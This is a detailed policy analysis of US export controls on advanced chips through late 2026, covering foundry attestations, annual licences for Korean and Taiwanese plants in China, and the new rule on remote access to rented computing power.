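The End-User Review Committee decides on these requests. It includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and considers the applicant's record and the strength of its home country's export controls. If the company applied on December 1, 2026, it would be an authorised designer until May 30, 2027, and TSMC could rely on its data sheet until then.

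During those months TSMC would report to BIS every quarter, giving the designer's name, address and contact person, the products and model numbers, and the quantity sold. TSMC must also complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility, is paying above the market price, or has technical leaders who also work for a company on a US screening list. A "yes" that TSMC cannot explain is a red flag, which it must look into before going ahead.

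The company could avoid all this by relying on ASE, one of the 24 packagers that BIS approved in 2025. ASE would attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, and TSMC could then ship without a licence. The quarterly reports cover only authorised designers, so BIS would not automatically learn the customer's name.

ASE would have to sign the attestation before it could examine the finished package, because TSMC needs the attestation to send ASE the wafers. SIA called an accurate attestation "impossible" at that stage. In practice ASE would be vouching for a plan, though it would also carry out that plan itself.

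The packaging plan matters because the limit applies to the whole package. Two of these dies in one package would have a count of 24 billion, which passes, but three would have 36 billion, which exceeds even the higher limit for 2027. The Munich company would then need approved or authorised status, or TSMC would have to treat the product as a 3A090.a chip and apply for a licence to ship it to Malaysia.

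### The November 2026 changes

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but it also limits who can use these routes. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, although the bureau normally writes its own regulations.

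Under the new rule, foundries and packagers can no longer attest for designers in certain countries. These are Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, Electronic Times, South Korea, 2026). The restriction applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Such a designer must now be approved or authorised. Designers that already have either status keep their existing route, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

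According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that split an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Splitting a chip this way could work because, at the H100's efficiency, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, and three of them would provide more computing power than an H100. The permitted chip would be somewhat weaker than this, because the official method counts transistors as if the designer had filled the silicon as densely as the process allows, which real designs rarely do. A chip above the 3A090 limits would still legally need a licence for China, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that one was needed.

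There is less public evidence that anyone has done this. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese chip companies that incorporate in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons for this arrangement, and it doesn't show that any of them supplied Huawei.

BIS justifies the change more broadly, saying it provides "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The old attestations gave BIS very little oversight, because a packager could confirm that a chip had 12 billion transistors without telling BIS who had ordered it. Now a designer in Singapore, for example, must identify itself to BIS, or the foundry must name it in a licence application.

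If the Munich company were in Penang, Malaysia, TSMC would need a licence to send it the same 12-billion-transistor car chip that it could receive in Germany on a packager's signature. The company could no longer rely on ASE. It also could not become an authorised designer while it waited for approval, because Malaysia is not in Country Group A:1 or A:5.

Chinese chip designers appear to have no way left to avoid the licence requirement. The 2025 rule bars companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent from both approved and authorised status, so the attestations were their only option. Unless BIS has changed those criteria, a Chinese phone company that has its processors made in Taiwan now faces the same licence requirement as a buyer of AI chips. BIS could still license harmless chips individually, but this restriction is much broader than one aimed only at front companies.

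### The burden on small designers

In 2025 BIS forecast 375 extra licence applications a year from the foundry rule, nearly four times the increase it later forecast for the H200. It also expected 1,704 other submissions a year, taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time for a foundry to complete a routine form, but it seems too little for a start-up to describe its ownership, unreleased products and record-keeping.

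Small companies also have more to lose from disclosure. Nvidia can publish its specifications because it has already launched its chips, but a start-up's main asset may be its plans for its next product. The attestations mattered to small companies because they required only an area and a process. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations, and expects the November change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, six of which are on the approved list.

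SIA proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be useful for training AI. But at the H100's efficiency, a chip of that size would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a high performance density, which is enough to put a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. SIA's fallback proposal is safer because it would limit the exemption to chips with neither high-bandwidth memory nor comparable fast connections between dies, and such chips would be harder to combine.

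The case for exempting prototypes is stronger. Several designers often share one wafer to test their designs cheaply, and each receives only a few hundred dies. SIA suggested a ceiling of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer for each shared production run. Even if all 600 dies had 30 billion transistors and the H100's computing power per transistor, they would together match only about 225 H100s. A customer could accumulate more over many runs, but BIS could prevent that with an annual limit.

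SIA also asked BIS to extend approved status to wholly owned subsidiaries of American companies. The request has mattered more since November, because an American company's design office in Singapore may need to rely on its parent's approval.

### The case for checking at the factory

The strongest argument for the rule is that very few companies can make these chips. BIS reasoned that this small group could check a much larger number of designers and packagers. A foundry also handles every die before it leaves the factory, and can stop production if a customer won't answer questions.

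The transistor count would flag a large AI processor even if the customer had lied to the foundry about who wanted it. Like the laboratory test for the H200, though, the count does not show where the chip will go.

The customer form is weaker. It would probably catch a hastily created shell company with no website and a freight forwarder's address, but it might miss an established designer like Sophgo or a well-funded front that rents an office, hires engineers and pays market prices. The questions about Chinese parent companies and shared technical staff are more useful, if the foundry does not rely only on the customer's answers.

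Foundries also have mixed incentives, since they earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. An outside laboratory exposed the Huawei die. BIS put TSMC on the list of approved packagers two months after ordering it to stop some shipments to China. Approving TSMC is defensible for measuring packages, which it can do as well as anyone, but less reassuring for judging customers. Still, the prospect of a $1 billion fine gives a foundry good reason to turn away a doubtful order.

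The rule cannot stop Huawei from using foundries in China. But those foundries probably could not make enough dies in 2024, because Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through an intermediary. While that shortage lasts, a check at TSMC or Samsung blocks a supply that China cannot easily replace.

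## Foreign-owned chip plants in China and the move to annual licences

South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix and Taiwan's TSMC own chip plants in China that need American machines, parts and software. BIS has known for years who runs these plants, so it has much less reason to doubt the named end user than with a little-known server company in Beijing. The dispute is over how often the owners must ask for permission, and for what. Until the end of 2025 they had standing approval, known as validated end user (VEU) status, but they now need a new licence every year.

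### What the plants make

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND, the memory that phones, laptops and data centres use to keep data when the power is off. The plant produces about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND, according to the South Korean news report *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (Kwon, 2026). SK hynix's plant in Dalian is the only source of NAND for its American subsidiary, Solidigm.

SK hynix also makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi. PolicyRisk's *SK Hynix Wuxi Fab* estimates that Wuxi makes about 40 per cent of the company's DRAM. The estimate is undated and may now be too high, because SK hynix started up a new DRAM plant in Korea in early 2026. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes processors rather than memory.

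The companies built or bought these plants before the United States restricted equipment for them. In 2020 SK hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel as part of a $9 billion deal. China is also a large market for memory. In the second quarter of 2026 Samsung and SK hynix together had 50.5 per cent of NAND sales there, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Kwon cites.

Leaving China would be expensive. In 2022 an SK hynix executive said the company might have to sell the Wuxi plant or move its machines to Korea in an "extreme situation", but the company quickly played down the remark, the South China Morning Post reported.

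A memory plant needs a steady supply of equipment even if it isn't expanding. Parts wear out, and because memory prices tend to fall, a plant that never improves its process eventually becomes too expensive to run. SK hynix disclosed in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, that it depends on a few manufacturers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan for its key equipment.

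### Approving a site

In October 2022 BIS restricted American equipment for plants in China that make advanced chips, including NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells. It gave Samsung and SK hynix permission to keep supplying their own plants there for one year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS replaced that permission with VEU status in October 2023 and said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harming supply chains.

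VEU status, which BIS created in 2007, covers a site rather than a single sale. To qualify, a company must tell the US government who owns it, which goods it wants, how each site will use them and how it will keep records. It must also agree to visits by US officials. The End-User Review Committee, which also vets chip designers under the foundry rule, decides whether to approve the company.

BIS then publishes the company's name, its approved sites and the goods that each site may receive. Any supplier can ship those goods to those sites without a licence. For example, an American toolmaker could send Xi'an an etching machine one month and spare parts the next without applying for either. VEU status never covers goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons, but the 2023 approvals covered most other American goods, software and technology for making chips.

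VEU status had no expiry date, so the companies could plan as if it would last. In July 2025 SK hynix was still reassuring investors that nothing had changed, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix reassures on China fabs with stable VEU status*. The US government announced the following month that it was withdrawing the status.

### The withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), announced on August 29, removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the list of validated end users, effective December 31. It also removed a plant that SK hynix had bought, which was still listed under its old name, "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)". TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

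That gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. An ordinary review can take 90 days, not counting pauses, so they had to apply within about a month to be sure of an answer in time.

BIS estimated that the change would bring 1,000 more licence applications a year, ten times the increase it later forecast for the H200. It also estimated 495 extra hours of paperwork, but this covers little more than filling in the general form and excludes the work of predicting what a plant will need. The estimate of 1,000 applications is probably too high, because BIS then introduced an annual licence that can replace many separate ones.

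### Approving a year's purchases

Each company now submits a yearly plan of the American equipment it expects to need. BIS licenses specific equipment and technology from that plan, up to set quantities. In December 2025, it granted SK hynix a licence for 2026. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported a similar approval for Samsung. TSMC also received one for its Nanjing plant, and said the licence allows shipments "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*). The approved lists are confidential, like other licensing files.

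The annual licence falls between VEU status and the separate licences that suppliers would otherwise need:

| | VEU status | Annual licence | Separate licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | A site and the types of goods it may receive | A list of goods for one year | One supplier's sale |
| Who supplies the information | The plant's owner, mainly once | The plant's owner, every year | Each supplier, for each sale |
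| Limit on quantity | None for the year | Set in advance | Set for each sale |
| When BIS can stop supplies | By withdrawing the status | By refusing the next licence | By refusing any sale |

The annual plan may be more useful to BIS than separate applications. A request for one etching machine doesn't show whether it will replace a worn-out machine or help fill a new production line. A full year's list makes expansion much easier to spot. Separate licences would give BIS more chances to refuse, but little new information about an end user it already knows.

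### Ordering beyond the licence

SK hynix disclosed that key equipment can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. If the company ordered a machine with a 13-month wait on January 2, 2026, the machine would arrive in February 2027, after the 2026 licence had expired. To receive it during 2026, SK hynix would have had to order it by late November 2025, before the company had the licence. The company must therefore reserve such machines without knowing whether it can ship them to China, and the toolmaker risks building one that its customer can't use there.

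Spare parts arrive faster, but their quantities are harder to predict. If a plant's licence covers 20 vacuum pumps and 25 fail, the plant needs further permission for the last five replacements. It can keep spares in stock, but the yearly limit restricts how many. A late licence would probably do little harm for a few weeks and much more once those stocks ran out. If Samsung's Xi'an plant lost a tenth of its output for three months, the company would lose about 4 per cent of its total NAND output for that period.

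There is little sign of such losses so far. SK hynix earned 40.3 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, its first under an annual licence, about five times as much as a year earlier. High demand from AI data centres explains most of that growth, but a serious interruption in Wuxi or Dalian would have been hard to hide. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung and SK hynix were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. They may be buying early in case the rules tighten, though strong demand for NAND would also have encouraged the spending.

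BIS had still not issued the licences for 2027 as of December 9, 2026, according to Kwon (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. That is not yet a strong sign of trouble, because news of TSMC's first annual licence came on the last day of 2025. But the companies must place orders for 2027 well before they know what BIS will allow.

Export licences generally last four years, so BIS could ease this problem by approving a list of goods for two or three years while keeping the same caps on quantity.

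### Upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian

When BIS withdrew VEU status, it said it intended to grant the companies licences to run their existing plants, but not licences to "expand capacity or upgrade technology". In a NAND plant, running the existing lines is hard to separate from expanding or upgrading them.

Samsung is converting Xi'an from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, according to Kwon's October report, which relays an account by Reuters. Its target is 5,000 wafers a month of the new type by December 2026 and 40,000 a year later. If each layer holds as much data as before, then:

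286 ÷ 200 = 1.43

40,000 × 1.43 = 57,200

The 40,000 new wafers would hold as much data as 57,200 of the old ones. Samsung says it is following US rules and is not expanding capacity. The claim about capacity can be true if capacity means the number of wafers, but the plant could still produce up to 43 per cent more memory from each wafer it converts.

SK hynix plans to upgrade its Dalian plant from 192-layer chips to chips with 240 or more layers. It has approval to make chips with up to 240 layers there, according to Kwon, and may ask for permission to develop chips with more than 300. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for either company's upgrade the United States had licensed. Some of it may have arrived under VEU status, or BIS may be applying its policy less strictly than it announced. The 240-layer approval suggests that, at least in Dalian, BIS allows upgrades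 up to a limit.

BIS has been firmer about new production lines. SK hynix wants to equip an empty cleanroom at its second Dalian plant, and argues that BIS should allow this because the company would not be building a new facility (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). The argument is weak because BIS's announced policy rules out extra capacity, whether or not it requires a new building.

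### The New York factory

SK hynix could offer US investment in return. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted to use revenue from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them. In late August 2026 its executives met Lutnick and Kessler, who seemed excited about the investment, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

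Nearly ten meetings followed, and Solidigm redrafted its licence applications several times in consultation with the Commerce Department. In late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion. The Treasury Department, which also had to waive limits on American investment in China, was waiting to see what Commerce did.

Commerce never formally refused, so Solidigm had no written explanation to respond to. If Solidigm was still negotiating over drafts, the 90-day limit on reviews had not started.

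On December 4, 2026, sources told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, and a spokesperson for the state's governor confirmed it. The spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. But one of the sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed (Reuters, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026). NAND prices had fallen in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Solidigm had also shelved a share sale that could have raised money for the factory.

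The missing licence was therefore not the only cause, but it may have been enough to stop the project, because Solidigm had made the factory conditional on it. Kessler's refusal to make an exception shows that BIS was willing to give up a large American investment to limit production in China.

### The dispute over the withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025) justified the withdrawal mainly on grounds of equal treatment. No American-owned chip plant in China had VEU status, and Kessler said the administration wanted to close loopholes that put US companies at a disadvantage. The comparison is odd for memory chips, because Micron, the largest American memory maker, has no wafer plant in China. But Micron competes with Samsung and SK hynix elsewhere and would benefit if their Chinese plants fell behind.

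Limiting expansion is a better reason for annual licences. Chipmaking machines last many years, and Korean ownership would not stop the Chinese government from seizing them in a crisis or engineers from taking their knowledge to a Chinese competitor. Each new production line in Dalian would add to the equipment and knowledge that the United States could lose control of.

South Korea's industry ministry responded to the withdrawal by telling the Commerce Department that stable operation of the plants mattered to the global chip supply. The companies' main concern is cost. A semiconductor expert told Kwon that the plants in China don't make the most advanced products but produce in large volumes, so their owners must keep upgrading equipment to cut costs.

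Competition within China strengthens the companies' case. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, mostly sells chips with 160 and 232 layers and already makes small quantities with 294. Its share of the Chinese market rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while the combined share of Samsung and SK hynix fell from 56 per cent to 50.5 per cent. The annual licences probably caused little of that shift, since the Korean plants kept running. But holding those plants at 192 or 200 layers would not keep more advanced NAND out of China, and would help YMTC take their customers.

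Congress seems inclined to protect the existing plants while tightening other controls. The defence bill text that the House Armed Services Committee released on December 8, 2026 includes the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment for China as strictly as the United States does. According to Kwon, the bill exempts existing plants whose owners are based outside China and other countries of concern. The exemption applies only to the new restrictions, so Samsung and SK hynix would still need their annual licences from BIS.

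## Overseas data centres and rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent one abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia chips and sells access to them over the internet. Its customer in Shanghai uploads data, trains a model and downloads the result, so the chips never enter China. Until November 2026, US rules rarely required anyone to tell BIS about such customers.

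### Why a licence missed the renter

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity as a cloud service was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS wrote both opinions years before it restricted AI chips.

Licence applications name a rental data centre's operator as the end user, not its customers, so they did not identify who was renting the computing power. The January 2026 rule requires a list of remote end users only for H200-class chips going to China or Macau.

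Many sales needed no licence application. A Malaysian-owned company could buy H200s, or even B200s, for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing a general requirement for that country and the buyer had no Chinese parent.

Renting chips is less secure for a company than owning them, because the operator can cut off access. But a model trained on rented chips works just as well as one trained on the company's own.

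### The May 2026 guidance

Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS restricted this in November 2023 by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company was located. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the requirement still applied.

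The doubt came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chips worldwide. In January 2025 the rule moved the licensing requirement for the most powerful chips (3A090.a) from its original section of the EAR into the new worldwide system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and exporters had to work out whether that included the older requirement the rule had moved. BIS had left the requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips in its original section, so for a year the rules for those chips were clearer.

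BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had created a loophole in May 2025, and that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped through it. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, officials spent the following week arguing privately about whether their policy had left a gap. Two days before the guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington.

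BIS's January 2026 rule gives some support to its position that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a licence. The rule applied a presumption of denial to these companies (Federal Register, 2026), which would have had little purpose if the sales needed no licence.

But an exporter could, in good faith, have read the May 2025 announcement differently. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an "ambiguity". BIS also allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

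The guidance dealt only with purchases. A Chinese company could still rent from a data centre that someone else owned.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to bring rented computing power under export controls. He told Congress that existing controls gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them through the cloud, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November 2026.

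BIS therefore had to work within its existing powers over exports, reexports and transfers. Its new rule requires a licence to move a chip if the exporter knows that a data centre will use it for certain rentals. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it. The rule has a firm legal basis for new chips, which have to cross a border to reach the data centre. It is more open to challenge for chips already abroad, and the Act would help most with those.

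### Who needs a licence

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires an exporter to get a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives customers remote access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, and if those customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

The EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies when there is a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese customer.

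The control covers chips in ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The H20 is below the 3A090 limits, so the control appears not to cover it.

In H200s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H200s to Chinese customers without a licence, but 758 would exceed the threshold by 656 TPP. That many chips would need 95 eight-chip servers, draw about 530 kilowatts and cost about $23 million at $30,000 each.

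A cluster of 757 chips is small for an AI data centre but enough for serious work. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips of about the same TPP. The same training would have taken a little over five months on 757.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has three sites and rents 300 H200s at each to Chinese customers:

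One site: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600

All three: 900 × 15,832 = 14,248,800

The operator needs a licence if the sites are linked but not if they are separate. A Chinese company could therefore rent 300 chips from each of three unrelated operators without any of them having to apply. Training one large model across the three would be difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results. Inference would be much easier to divide, since each site could serve different users.

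It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. But Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which would make more sense if those customers shared one limit. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H200s each would exceed a shared limit, but each would be far below an individual one.

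### Later changes of use

The EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, which may need its own licence. BIS relies on this rule to cover chips that have already left the United States.

Suppose Nvidia ships 5,000 H200s to a data centre in Osaka that serves only Japanese customers. A year later the operator rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Nvidia has done nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies even if the operator was not a party to the original sale.

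The operator also can't avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content are usually exempt from US control under the EAR's "de minimis" provisions, but those provisions do not apply here if the seller knows of the prohibited use.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption should matter most to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models.

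An H200 can do either job. To use the exemption, the data centre's operator must know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Cloud operators normally can't read their customers' programs, so many will have to rely on what the customer tells them. They might notice some misuse from patterns of power consumption or network traffic, but recommender systems also need training, which would make misuse harder to detect.

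### Reviewing a rental

BIS reviews applications under the new remote-access control case by case, which is more favourable than its policy for many sales. For example, an application for Tencent's Japanese subsidiary to buy B200s for its own data centre in Osaka faces a presumption of denial, but a Japanese operator's application to rent Tencent the same number of B200s does not.

There is a reasonable case for treating rentals more favourably. The Japanese operator keeps the chips and can cut Tencent off if BIS revokes the licence, which gives BIS leverage that it lacks over H200s already in China. American officials may also find it easier to inspect a data centre in Osaka than one in Shenzhen. But cutting off access would not stop Tencent from using a model it has already trained and downloaded.

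### The threshold and the H200 licences

The rental threshold looks very low beside the licences that BIS granted for China itself. By May 2026 it had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba. A licence for that many H200s would cover:

75,000 × 15,832 = 1,187,400,000

1,187,400,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 98.95

That is about 99 times the rental threshold. An operator needs a licence at the threshold, but BIS could approve a rental of any size, so the comparison does not mean that the United States allows 75,000 chips in China but forbids 758 in Malaysia. The rental rule is more lenient in one respect, because a direct sale to China needs a licence even for one H200.

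The rental rule also covers chips such as the B200, which the January policy leaves under a presumption of denial for China. China received far fewer H200s than were approved.

The two rules may still be inconsistent. BIS calls the computing power above the threshold "significant" and warns that companies could use it for models that support weapons development or cyber-espionage. The same would be true of 75,000 H200s in China. Renting Nvidia chips abroad also keeps Chinese companies using American technology, as the H200 sales were meant to do, and lets an operator withdraw the chips. The rules may differ because BIS issued the January one itself, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November one.

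### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. An ordinary review can also take 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat would be serious for a cloud company that plans to buy each new generation of chips, but weak for one that already has all the chips it needs.

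Applying for a licence also carries a risk, because an operator would have to describe its existing rentals to a government that may regard some of them as unlawful. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. An operator could cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 in its defence, but some may prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly.

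### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales to BIS.

The exclusion does not remove the separate control on rentals. A data centre in Malaysia would be treated as follows:

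| Owner | Rents 1,000 H200s to Chinese companies | Licence for the country | Licence for the rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | No | No, but the exporter must report | No |
| American | Yes | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |
| Japanese | No | Yes | No |
| Japanese | Yes | Yes | Yes |

American cloud companies therefore have an advantage over local, Japanese and European competitors in these five countries, even when none of them has a Chinese customer. BIS can partly justify this because it can investigate a company in Seattle more easily than one in Jakarta. But a foreign operator with a clean record may reasonably see the rule as protection for its American rivals.

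Someone trying to divert chips could set up in a country not on the list, but the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Megaspeed

Singapore and Malaysia are central to the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

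The US Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out on-site checks and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who formerly led the company. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

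Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The American government's statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Neither statement is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

Moving controlled chips into China without a licence would be illegal, and lying about where servers were going could be too. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips, but BIS's old opinions suggest that the rental itself was lawful before November 2026. Megaspeed's ownership could also matter, because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence to buy the chips.

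*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information, which also covered the new rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, links her to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The lower figure is nearly three times the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, although it may cover a much longer period. If it is roughly right, Megaspeed alone accounted for more Nvidia sales than the H200 licensing policy had by then.

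The administration was also divided over Megaspeed. In the week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

Under the November rule, Nvidia would need a licence to ship advanced chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia, and another control would apply to that company's rentals to Chinese customers. BIS could then compare the licence application with what its agents found on site, but it would still depend on the company to describe its customers truthfully.

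### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. BIS published that rule in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies in the first, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau in the third, and all others in the second.

Under the AI diffusion rule, a second-tier country could have received chips with a total TPP of 790,000,000 over a set period, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It could have doubled that quota if its government made certain commitments to the United States. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and BIS abandoned the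 rule in May 2025.

The quotas would have limited rentals without anyone having to identify the renters. If Malaysia could import only 50,000 chips, Chinese companies could rent no more than 50,000 there, even if every operator lied about its customers. But the quotas also restricted countries whose data centres had no Chinese customers. The November rule sets no national limit, but it works only if exporters and operators find out who is using the chips.

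BIS kept part of the old rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the provision that brings certain foreign-made advanced chips under the EAR still applies worldwide.

### The licences for G42 and Humain

US policy in the Persian Gulf still included trading chips for government commitments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that BIS would oversee. Even if each chip had only the H200's much lower TPP, 35,000 of them would have 46 times the computing power of the later rental threshold.

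Both companies were backed by agreements between their home governments and the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in the same week as the approvals.

G42 also had a longer record for officials to assess than Humain, which was only about six months old. G42 had cut ties with Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The two companies nevertheless received the same allowance, which suggests that diplomacy influenced the quantities at least as much as the evidence each company could provide about itself.

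An agreement between governments can make disclosure more reliable. Abu Dhabi can order G42 to admit inspectors, whereas Beijing may stop a Chinese buyer from naming its customers. The agreement also makes a licence harder to refuse or revoke, because BIS would be upsetting a partner government as well as a company.

### Nvidia's warning and the objections

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business".

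For a large operator, Nvidia's test is much looser than BIS's rule. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips, a company with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and pass. Those 4,900 chips have a combined TPP of 77.6 million, more than six times the threshold. A small company that rented out 500 H200s, all to Chinese customers, would fail Nvidia's test but need no licence for remote access.

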